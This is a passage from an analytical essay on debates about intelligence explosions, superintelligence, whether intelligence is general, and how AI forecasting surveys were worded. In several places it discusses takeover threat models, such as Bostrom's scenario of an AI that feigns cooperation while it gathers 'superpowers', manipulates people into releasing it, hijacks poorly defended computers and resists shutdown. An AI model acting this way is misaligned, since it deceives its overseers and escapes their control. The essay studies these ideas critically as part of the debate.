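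Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be computer copies of human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives this as a reason Hanson's position now seems less relevant. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano also argued for a gradual takeoff, using some of Hanson's arguments and some new ones.

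### The growth equation

The simplest mathematical model of an intelligence explosion is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = c\,I^{k}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence on some scale, $t$ is time and $dI/dt$ is the rate at which intelligence grows. The constant $c$ sets the overall speed, and the exponent $k$ determines how much faster a more intelligent system improves. If intelligence doubles, the rate of growth rises by about 41% when $k$ is 0.5, doubles when $k$ is 1 and quadruples when $k$ is 2.

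With $I = 1$ at the start and $c = 1$, the solutions are $(1 + t/2)^2$ for $k = 0.5$, $e^t$ for $k = 1$ and $1/(1-t)$ for $k = 2$.

| Time $t$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | diverges |

Halfway to $t = 1$, the three systems are not very different. At $t = 1$, the first has reached 2.25 and the second about 2.72, while the third, with $k = 2$, has passed every finite number. No real machine would become infinitely intelligent, so the third model must become inaccurate before then, but it could still describe a period of extremely fast growth.

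*Hard Takeoff* compares a bond owner who spends the interest, and so gets the same amount each year ($k = 0$), with one who uses it to buy more bonds and gets compound interest ($k = 1$). Yudkowsky argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, progress should either peter out or go "foom", and that landing in between would take an unlikely coincidence. The equation partly supports this, because growth is exactly exponential only if $k$ is exactly 1. But with $k = 0.5$ the system doesn't peter out, reaching 36 at $t = 10$ and 2,601 at $t = 100$.

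The constant $c$ matters just as much. If $t$ is in years and $c$ is 0.01, a system with $k = 2$ takes fifty years to double its intelligence and a century to diverge. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* made a similar point about the simpler equation, which has no special value separating fast from slow, and asked why Yudkowsky hadn't estimated the growth rate. Yudkowsky had said in the post that such estimates were hopeless, since real progress would be full of jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls. When someone else objected that he then couldn't know which curves were unlikely, he replied that the range of speeds people would experience as gradual was a tiny part of the whole range. This is a reasonable guess about $c$ if nothing is known about the speed, but the fact that the system improves itself does not support it.

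*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that some of the contrast comes from the form of the equation. When the growth rate is a power of $I$, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If the growth rate is $I$ multiplied by its own logarithm, growth is still faster than exponential, but $I$ stays finite at all times. A system that starts at $I = 2$ reaches about 6.6 at $t = 1$ and about 168 at $t = 2$.

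The same paper argues that divergence requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. Yudkowsky had described such a case in 1996: computers double in speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If each generation needs a new chip factory or even a few weeks of testing, the intervals cannot keep shrinking towards zero.

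### What nobody could measure

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction instead of a bond. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because this number was above 1, the reaction kept growing, doubling about every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same multiplication factor and no dependence on late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, knew enough physics to calculate roughly when the reaction would become self-sustaining, but Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had comparable knowledge of how hard it is to improve a mind.

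He described three possibilities, depending on how much further improvement each improvement pays for:

- **Fizzle.** If performance grows only with the logarithm of effort, reinvestment achieves almost nothing. With logarithms to base 2, an effort of 1,000 yields about 9.97. Adding that to the effort raises the yield to about 9.98, where it stays.
- **Combustion.** Each improvement pays for slightly more than one other, as in today's economy. AI gradually does more of the work, and growth speeds up over a period in which people have some chance to react.
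- **Explosion.** Each improvement quickly pays for many more. The first AI to achieve this rewrites its software or gets hold of far more computers, and soon leaves everyone else behind.

Yudkowsky proposed that people on each side write down their assumed returns on investment precisely enough that historical evidence could rule some of them out. He thought self-improvement itself could be defined more loosely. If someone asks why fire is hot, he wrote, it is better to point at the hot orange stuff than to define fire as the release of phlogiston, which is a theory of fire and belongs in the answer. He objected to definitions that made an explosion impossible by requiring something irrelevant. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, for example, required an isolated program to increase its own complexity, meaning the length of its shortest description. This can provably happen only very slowly,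 but a machine might invent dangerous technology without doing it.

This is a good objection to a definitional move, but Yudkowsky's own description had become much broader since 2008. It now covered an AI, or a whole population of AIs, that rewrites its code, writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers. A company full of AI programs could do all of that. Self-improvement in this broader sense is easier to observe, but it is also closer to what Hanson said economies had always done, so observing it is weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion is coming.

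Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used a ratio instead of an exponent:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

$O$ is optimisation power, the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Some of the effort comes from people and some from the system itself. If the system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence and $R$ stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially once it contributes most of the effort.

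If $O$ is proportional to $I$, the ratio gives an exponent $k$ that depends on how recalcitrance changes with intelligence. Constant recalcitrance gives $k = 1$. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, $k$ is 2 and the model diverges. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, $k$ is 0.5, and if it rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Whether there is an explosion therefore depends on how quickly improvement gets harder as the system gets better.

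Sebastian Benthall pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that nobody had units for these quantities. Without an independent way to measure recalcitrance, the ratio cannot be falsified, because any result can be explained afterwards. If a project makes slow progress despite great effort, its recalcitrance must have been high, and if it suddenly speeds up, its recalcitrance must have fallen. The ratio is still a useful way to organise the question, but it does not predict anything until someone estimates $R$ in advance.

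Intelligence was also hard to measure. Yudkowsky usually defined it as efficient optimisation across many domains, meaning the ability to hit small targets among a huge number of possibilities without wasting computation. He conceded that this did not correspond very directly to most things historians can observe. Legg and Hutter's score has a maximum, so it could not grow without limit however capable a system became.

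The choice of scale can also change the shape of the curve. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a chess program's rating. If its computing power doubles every two years, the program improves exponentially when measured in computing power and linearly when measured in rating points, and both descriptions are correct. Divergence depends less on the choice of scale, because a quantity that goes to infinity at a certain date does so on any scale that has no upper limit. But nobody expects to observe that, and we can't say whether progress has been linear or exponential until we choose a scale.

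### The "Curve of Capability"

This problem came up repeatedly in a 2010 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many people took Yudkowsky's argument seriously. A user, rwallace, who worked on AI and said he had once believed in foom, wrote *The Curve of Capability*. He claimed that each equal increase in capability generally requires a doubling of resources. Adding half a megabyte of memory to a computer in the 1980s had felt about as useful as adding 2,048 megabytes to one some twenty years later, because each upgrade doubled the memory. Chess programs followed the same rule, and so did chip design. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, but each new generation takes twice as much computing power to design.

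Human evolution was the obvious exception. Brains grew only about threefold in five or six million years, yet a minor ape came to dominate the planet. rwallace argued that chimpanzees were already highly developed in other ways and lacked only the ability to use symbols, whereas computers were not missing anything comparable. Yudkowsky replied that this was a bare assertion, since there might be other such jumps, for instance when a program starts to modify its own code. He had long treated human evolution as evidence that moderate changes to a brain could produce enormous gains.

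rwallace asked whether any weight of evidence would convince Yudkowsky, or whether foom was a matter of "absolute, unshakable faith". Another user, wedrifid, said it was ridiculous to suggest that the theory was unfalsifiable, because it plainly made a prediction. rwallace asked whether it made any others. He said that his own view would be false if partly closed loops, such as programming tools or chip design, showed sustained faster-than-exponential improvement. He also mentioned Eurisko, an early program that could modify its own rules. He said a practical method for quickly solving a famous class of hard computing problems would also prove his view wrong.

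It was a fair question, and rwallace deserves credit for answering it himself, but his test was less clear than it looked. One user mentioned RSA-129, a number experts had expected to take an immense time to factor until new algorithms made it possible within a few years. rwallace answered that such a breakthrough usually solves only a small part of a larger problem. Another user complained that there is always a larger problem, so this was a way to "automate a moving goal post". Someone else noticed that "the same increase" could mean a fixed number of points or a fixed percentage. rwallace chose the percentage, which allows much faster growth than the chess ratings he had started with.

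The test also suited rwallace's definition better than Yudkowsky's from 2008. rwallace thought partly closed loops were good evidence about fully closed ones, but someone who held Yudkowsky's definition could accept that chip design had never exploded and still expect a mind that rewrites itself to do so. A fair test would have needed an event that both sides expected before the loop closed but whose outcome they predicted differently, and nobody in the exchange suggested one. The wider charge that the case for catastrophe is unfalsifiable grew out of disputes like this.

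### Limits from data and the environment

Benthall tried to settle the matter with theory. Prediction is part of almost any kind of intelligence, he argued, so if a system can't greatly improve its own predictions, there will be no explosion. He considered an ideal predictor that starts with some expectations and updates them correctly as evidence comes in. There are four ways for it to do better:

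- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with better expectations, but by definition these are whatever it did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It can get better data, but then it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concluded that a system would mostly need more hardware and data to become more intelligent. If these become harder to get as the system improves, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) rises with intelligence, and growth could be linear.

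His point about data is strong. A machine cannot work out from first principles what an unfamiliar virus does to a human cell, and some experiments take months no matter who designs them. His argument from the limits on calculation is less persuasive, because a limit restricts only a system close to it. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains were close to what physics allows, and Yudkowsky had already answered in 2008 that very high limits would not prevent a foom. A system could become far better than people at using existing data long before its calculations were perfect.

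Benthall's argument also depends on the word "autonomous". He asks what a system can do by changing only itself, and counts new hardware and data as contributions from its surroundings. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined that an AI whose progress had almost stalled could speed up by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting more computers. Benthall's analysis rules out an explosion only in a system that can't acquire more hardware or data. It leaves Yudkowsky's scenario open, depending on how quickly the cost of hardware and data rises. Benthall accepted that his argument was not decisive.

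François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a body, an environment and a set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire normal human abilities, and most people with extremely high IQs do not solve the world's great problems. Much of what people call their intelligence is in books, tools and institutions outside their heads. If so, a better brain alone is not enough, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does little if every other machine stays the same.

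Yudkowsky published a reply that year. He agreed that no mind could do well in every conceivable environment, but argued that the real world is orderly enough for one kind of mind to do well in very many of them, as humans do and chimpanzees do not. This answers the strongest version of Chollet's claim, because an environment can limit what a mind achieves without making differences between minds unimportant. The reply is less effective against the weaker version, that even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for experiments, equipment and other people.

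Chollet's other main example was science. Scientists use discoveries to make more discoveries, and the number of researchers has grown exponentially, yet by his estimate progress has been roughly linear because new results get harder to find. He regarded science as a recursively self-improving system that had not exploded. Yudkowsky did not accept it as a test, since the scientists' brains had stayed the same. Whether progress looks linear also depends on how one counts discoveries, just as chess progress depends on whether one counts rating points or computing power. But an AI system that did most of the research on its own successors would fit both men's descriptions of self-improvement, so neither could reject its results as evidence by saying that the system was not self-improving.

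## Superintelligence and the dispute over whether intelligence is general, 2014–2025

While Hanson, Yudkowsky and others argued about how a machine might become superintelligent, a second argument developed over the word "superintelligence". Some people drew conclusions directly from its definition, and others replied that nothing could meet that definition because no intelligence is general.

### What a superintelligence can do by definition

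In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows for a few exceptions, some of which are unavoidable. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky points out that no machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. He therefore counts a machine as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either far better than all humans or optimal.

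The domains go well beyond mathematics and chess. Earlier versions of Bostrom's definition mentioned scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The book picks out six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as improving the AI's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Strategy means reaching distant goals despite opposition, and social manipulation includes persuading people to let the AI out of their control.

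By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence is a better strategist than any person who tries to stop it. Someone who objects that people would outwit the machine is describing a less capable one. The open questions are whether a superintelligence can exist, when one might, and what goals it would have.

The definition compares the machine with individual humans, but step 5 of the argument for catastrophe requires a machine that can defeat humanity as a whole, including its armies, institutions and other computers. The best lawyer in the world can still lose to a hundred good ones. Bostrom allowed for this by calling an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario, an AI that is good at improving itself develops whatever superpowers it lacks during an intelligence explosion, and pretends to be cooperative while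 it prepares, before acting openly. A machine could therefore be superintelligent without having any superpowers, and whether it could gain them depends on the returns to self-improvement, which nobody could measure.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, had cited the fairly small growth in brain size that made humans dominant. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2015) replied that a much larger increase in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect (quoted in *Superintelligence 8*). Bostrom compared a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but do not rule them.

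One member of the reading group made a point like Chollet's: people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but far less powerful, because they had much less accumulated knowledge. A machine that had read most of what people have written would not have that disadvantage.

Superintelligence is easier to recognise if it is defined by cognitive performance, but that definition leaves Davis's question open. Defining it by superpowers answers the question, since the ability to out-plan all of civilisation is already a kind of power, but makes it much harder to show that any machine could qualify.

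### A proof that nobody could predict it

The clearest attempt to get a conclusion about superintelligence out of its definition is a short proof by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

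1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof depends on its definition of superintelligence and uses no evidence about machines. No observation could count against it, because any system that people managed to predict would, by definition, not be a superintelligence.

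At most, the contradiction shows that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. People might still predict nearly all of them, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions could be better than chance. Nobody can precisely and consistently predict the behavior of less intelligent animals, such as cats, either.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, someone with a second copy could run it on the same inputs and learn its decisions in advance, without being clever. Step 4 compares overall ability, but predicting a particular decision is a single task, and the less intelligent party can be good at it. For example, a grandmaster's sister may know which opening he will play, even though she would lose to him every time.

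A superintelligence's speed could also make predictions of its decisions useless. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, describes the three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, and a collective one consists of many smaller intellects working together. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A person might be able to work out what a speed superintelligence would decide, but the answer might come ten years late, which is a different obstacle from the one in the proof.

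People can predict outcomes and limits without predicting each decision, and those predictions matter more for safety. Deep Blue's programmers did not know its next move, but as Yampolskiy himself notes, they could predict that it would try to win. They could also predict that its moves would be legal. His paper quotes several other people on what would remain predictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some futures, and contributors to Arbital, a website about AI alignment, thought that even a superintelligence could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals.

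The argument for catastrophe needs some predictions of this kind. Step 4 forecasts that a superintelligence will gather resources and resist being switched off, and Yampolskiy agrees that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. If superintelligence were completely unpredictable, nobody could know this. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, comes close to claiming that it is. The report compares the arrival of superintelligence to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which people cannot foresee what happens. Taken literally, this comparison would rule out forecasts of doom as well as paradise.

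The proof is best defended as a weaker claim. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore cannot predict its exact moves, at least without a machine's help. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) makes the same point about Deep Blue's programmers. This version covers one domain at a time and excludes the second copy of the program, so it avoids most of the gaps above. It also explains why confidence in a chess program makes people surer that it will win but no surer of its next move.

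This narrower principle means that engineers cannot approve a superhuman system by checking everything it will do, so they have to rely on design features that make it safe whatever it does. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for completely safe AI, and that partial safety is not good enough when humanity's existence is at stake. The chess argument does not establish this, since it leaves open how many reliable limits engineers can find.

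A better reason to worry about those limits is that a superintelligence might succeed by a method that people had never imagined and so had not guarded against. Nobody in the tenth century could have listed what a twentieth-century army would be able to do, although people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. This argument rests on history and does not depend on any definition of superintelligence.

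### Is anything more intelligent than a person?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that the phrase "smarter than any person", which Yampolskiy took for granted, has no clear meaning. Intelligence has many dimensions, he wrote, so there is no single scale on which machines could surpass people. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also denied that human minds are general-purpose, and expected that a machine built to do everything would do each thing worse than a specialised one.

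Intelligence can have many dimensions and still be compared. There may be no single quantity called athletic ability, but an Olympic decathlete is better than a six-year-old at all ten events. Bostrom's definition similarly requires a machine to be better than people in virtually every domain. Kelly's point matters for mixed cases, such as a machine that is better than people at planning but worse at judging character, because the definition gives no overall ranking there. His claim about specialised machines is more substantial, because it concerns what engineers can build. But a superintelligence could be worse at every task than a machine specialised for that task and still meet the definition, which only requires it to be better than people.

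The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, was more concerned with how people judge machines. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he distinguished performance from competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, it is safe to assume that they know roughly what shape a frisbee is and whether one can eat it. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the same caption without being able to answer either question. Today's chatbots can answer both, but his warning against inferring a wide range of abilities from one impressive result still applies.

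Brooks also complained that when he questioned fears about AGI, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He called this an argument from magic, because no claim about a future technology can be falsified if the technology has no stated limits. The objection is fair to anyone who uses the definition of superintelligence to show that one is coming, but less fair to Bostrom, who argued separately that a superintelligence could exist.

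Brooks assumed that people worried about AI risk expected an unusually demanding form of intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote his view that they confused recent advances in one aspect of AI with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". The argument for catastrophe does not require sentience, so on Bostrom's account a machine could be dangerous long before it met this standard.

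Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the word "general". According to Columbia Engineering, he told an audience there that he hated the term AGI because humans are "highly specialized". He argued that people feel general only because they can't consider problems they are unable to think of.

He and three co-authors later made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They accuse others of circular reasoning for defining generality by what humans can do and then concluding that humans are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it is not hard to write a program that easily beats him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people do very poorly.

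All of this may be true, but step 5 needs only a machine that beats people at the things people do, such as planning, persuading and inventing. It doesn't need abilities that people lack, such as finding moths in the dark. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but their own goal is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. They want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. A machine that had adapted in this way to every human task would come very close to Bostrom's superintelligence.

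Another version of the objection is that intelligence is only a collection of task-specific rules of thumb, with no general principle behind them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that a machine that had mastered all these rules would still be dangerous. That seems right, though such a machine might take longer to build, since engineers would have to supply the rules one by one or find a method that learns them.

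### No free lunch

Sceptics about general intelligence often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known one in 1997. It shows that all search methods that never check the same place twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning from examples.

Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence, where each digit is 0 or 1, and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. Whatever the first three digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1. A program that always repeats the third digit is therefore right for 8 of the 16 sequences, and so is a program that always picks the opposite digit or follows any other rule. Learning from the first three digits doesn't help because, across all possible sequences, they contain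 no information about the fourth.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. That use is legitimate, since no method can be best at everything. But the theorem does not rule out machines surpassing people across the full range of human activities, because real-world problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern, but the real world has many patterns, such as objects staying where people leave them and children resembling their parents.

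Now suppose that digits rarely change, so that only the eight sequences with at most one change ever occur. The program that repeats the last digit is right for 6 of the 8, and the program that picks the opposite is right for 2. Both have the same average over all 16 sequences, but the first is far better on the eight that occur. Legg and Hutter's formula relies on the same idea when it gives simple environments more weight.

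The theorem also applies to people. Averaged over all possible problems, Magnus Carlsen does no better than someone who moves at random. Humans are still good at chess, medicine and war, so the theorem does not rule out a machine that is better than they are at all three.

A more practical version of the argument does not depend on the theorem. Any real system has limited energy and computing power, so one that concentrates on a single task should do it better than one that divides its resources among many. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes so well because its designers built it for that task. They doubt that a machine that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry would be the best at either. They also note that training on several tasks can harm performance when the tasks compete, although it can help when they have something in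 common.

How much performance a system loses by being general is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one pair of tasks to another. But a general system can run AlphaFold to predict protein structures, much as a biologist does, without having that ability itself.

### LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025

The dispute became public in December 2025, when LeCun was about to leave Meta. He said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that there was "no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

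Goldfeder and colleagues use the term "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, which covers all computable environments. Hassabis called a system generally intelligent if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought that human brains and the large models behind today's chatbots both roughly qualify. He accepted the practical lesson of no free lunch, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets.

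They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that humans "suck" at it because they cannot remember enough lines of play. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues replied that even if a brain could in theory learn anything computable, a real one has limited time, memory and attention, and handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and LeCun could therefore both be right, since Hassabis was describing what a brain could learn without limits and LeCun what it does within them. Neither meaning helps much in deciding whether a machine has general intelligence. With unlimited memory, a home computer from the 1980s could compute anything computable, but nobody would call it intelligent. If a system has to handle most possible problems,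 nothing will ever qualify. Hassabis's point about the 747 is stronger than his point about computability, because it shows that people can do a great deal that they didn't evolve to do.

LeCun's and Hassabis's forecasts differed less than their language suggested. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), both men doubted that these models were a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" it. They disagreed about timing. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while Hassabis thought it possible within five years, according to a later report in The Decoder. But LeCun also believed that machines would eventually reach the human level, so he did not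 reject step 1 either.

LeCun has a more specific argument against language models, and it is easier to test than anything either man said about generality. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability $e$ of being wrong, and the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that a text of $n$ pieces contains no error is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

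With an error rate of 1% per piece, a text of 100 pieces is correct about 37% of the time, and a text of 1,000 pieces about once in 23,000 attempts. Goldfeder and colleagues repeat this argument and conclude that long tasks will be unreliable. But AI agents now complete tasks that require far more than 1,000 pieces of text. The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't describe these agents, which can run the code they have written, see that it fails and correct it, so an early mistake need not ruin the result.

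LeCun's confidence about safety does not depend on his view of generality. On the podcast he said that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. This objection to steps 3 and 4, which concern the machine's goals, would be just as strong if intelligence were perfectly general. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction in an October 2026 interview, which also covered recent incidents of AI "going rogue".

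### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler accepted the idea of general capability but doubted that it had to belong to a single agent. His 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many separate systems each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can come to cover any task people want done.

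Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine. One AI service reads the research, another proposes molecules, a third plans the trials, and a fourth checks the others' work for mistakes. Together they might do better than any team of scientists, but none has any goals once its part is finished. People choose which services to use and what to do with the results.

This fits one established use of "superintelligence", which, according to Wikipedia, can describe a property of problem-solving systems, such as a superintelligent translator, whether or not they are agents that act in the world. Bostrom's collective superintelligence is also made of smaller intellects. Drexler rejected the assumption that a superintelligent system must resemble a person with plans of its own.

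His model mainly changes step 3 of the argument for catastrophe, in which "the system" pursues goals that differ from what people want. With services, there may be no single system to have such goals, in which case steps 4 and 5 would not apply. Steps 1 and 2 still hold in a different form, because AI services can speed up AI research. Each advance could still speed up the next until progress became extremely fast, without any machine having to rewrite its own mind. Drexler did not think this made the world safe, since people could use the services to do terrible things or deliberately build a dangerous agent.

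The main objection predates the report. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn more by choosing what to try next. If so, companies would have strong reasons to turn their services into agents even if the work could be done without them.

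The services might also combine to form an agent. If one service sets long-term plans and others carry them out, the combination can behave as though it has a lasting goal. Similarly, a company can pursue profit for a century even though each employee does a limited job for limited hours. Drexler's definition makes each service bounded, but someone still has to check whether the combined system is bounded.

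AI agents in 2026 fit his model only in part. People usually give an agent a particular job, and it stops when the job is done. Developers often divide large projects among several agents and use separate models to check their work, much as Drexler described. Many models are also specialised internally. Goldfeder and colleagues regard designs that send different queries to different parts of the network as an admission that specialisation works.

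Drexler expected general capability to come from a collection of services built for separate jobs, but today each agent in a team already has much of it. The same model can write software and plan a marketing campaign, and a team may consist of many copies of it with different instructions. The people who deploy an agent set most of the limits on its task, time and resources, so a customer who wants an agent with an open-ended goal can often get one by changing the instructions and giving it more access.

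## How the wording of surveys and forecasting questions changed the answers, 2012–2026

While Bostrom was working on *Superintelligence*, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked experts when machines would reach roughly the human level. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because it would have associated their questionnaire with one group of researchers, and "human-level intelligence" because some people resisted the idea. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, and defined it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

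One expert wrote back that they could not say what a typical human was, but eventually agreed to answer. The word "most" was a bigger problem, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether they meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. If a country has a thousand professions but half its workers are in just fifty of them, such as driving, selling and cleaning, a machine that mastered those fifty could do the jobs of half the workforce but only 5% of the professions.

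Müller and Bostrom approached four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
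| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The overall median matched that of the AGI conference participants, who gave 72 of the 170 answers. They had chosen to attend meetings about AGI and were the most likely of the four groups to reply. The medians of the other three groups were eight to ten years later, although everyone had read the same definition.

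The survey also asked about step 2 of the argument for catastrophe, in which AGI leads to superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI existing, and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8%. These answers depend on what kind of machine people had in mind. Someone who pictured a machine that could drive, sell and clean had less reason to expect superintelligence within two years than someone who pictured one that could do physics.

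### Every task and every occupation

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues ran similar surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They kept the name HLMI but set a much higher standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore aspects of tasks where simply being human is an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

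The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about four times as many as in 2022. All had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, only two of which the 2022 survey had used. The 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The corresponding year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. Part of the difference between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the 2016 survey's 2061 may be due to the later question being harder to satisfy, so the two dates alone don't show that experts had become much more pessimistic about progress.

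In 2023, 774 people answered another question, about jobs. The question defined an occupation as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and repeated the instructions about juries and feasibility. "Full automation of labor" would arrive when all occupations were fully automatable. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey.

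In 2023 the expected dates for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. By comparison, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI only 11 years earlier than the rest. It is also strange that researchers expected full automation to come after HLMI. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. Full automation should then be possible by the time HLMI arrives, or slightly later.

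Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists, but they offer several possible reasons. One, which is unlikely to explain much of it, is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the other question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. The HLMI forecast rose from 10% by 2027 to 50% by 2047, so it was perhaps 30% by 2037, while the forecast for full automation by 2037 was 10%. If the assumption about disruption were the only difference between the questions, researchers would have had to put the chance of a disaster derailing science within fourteen years at about two thirds.

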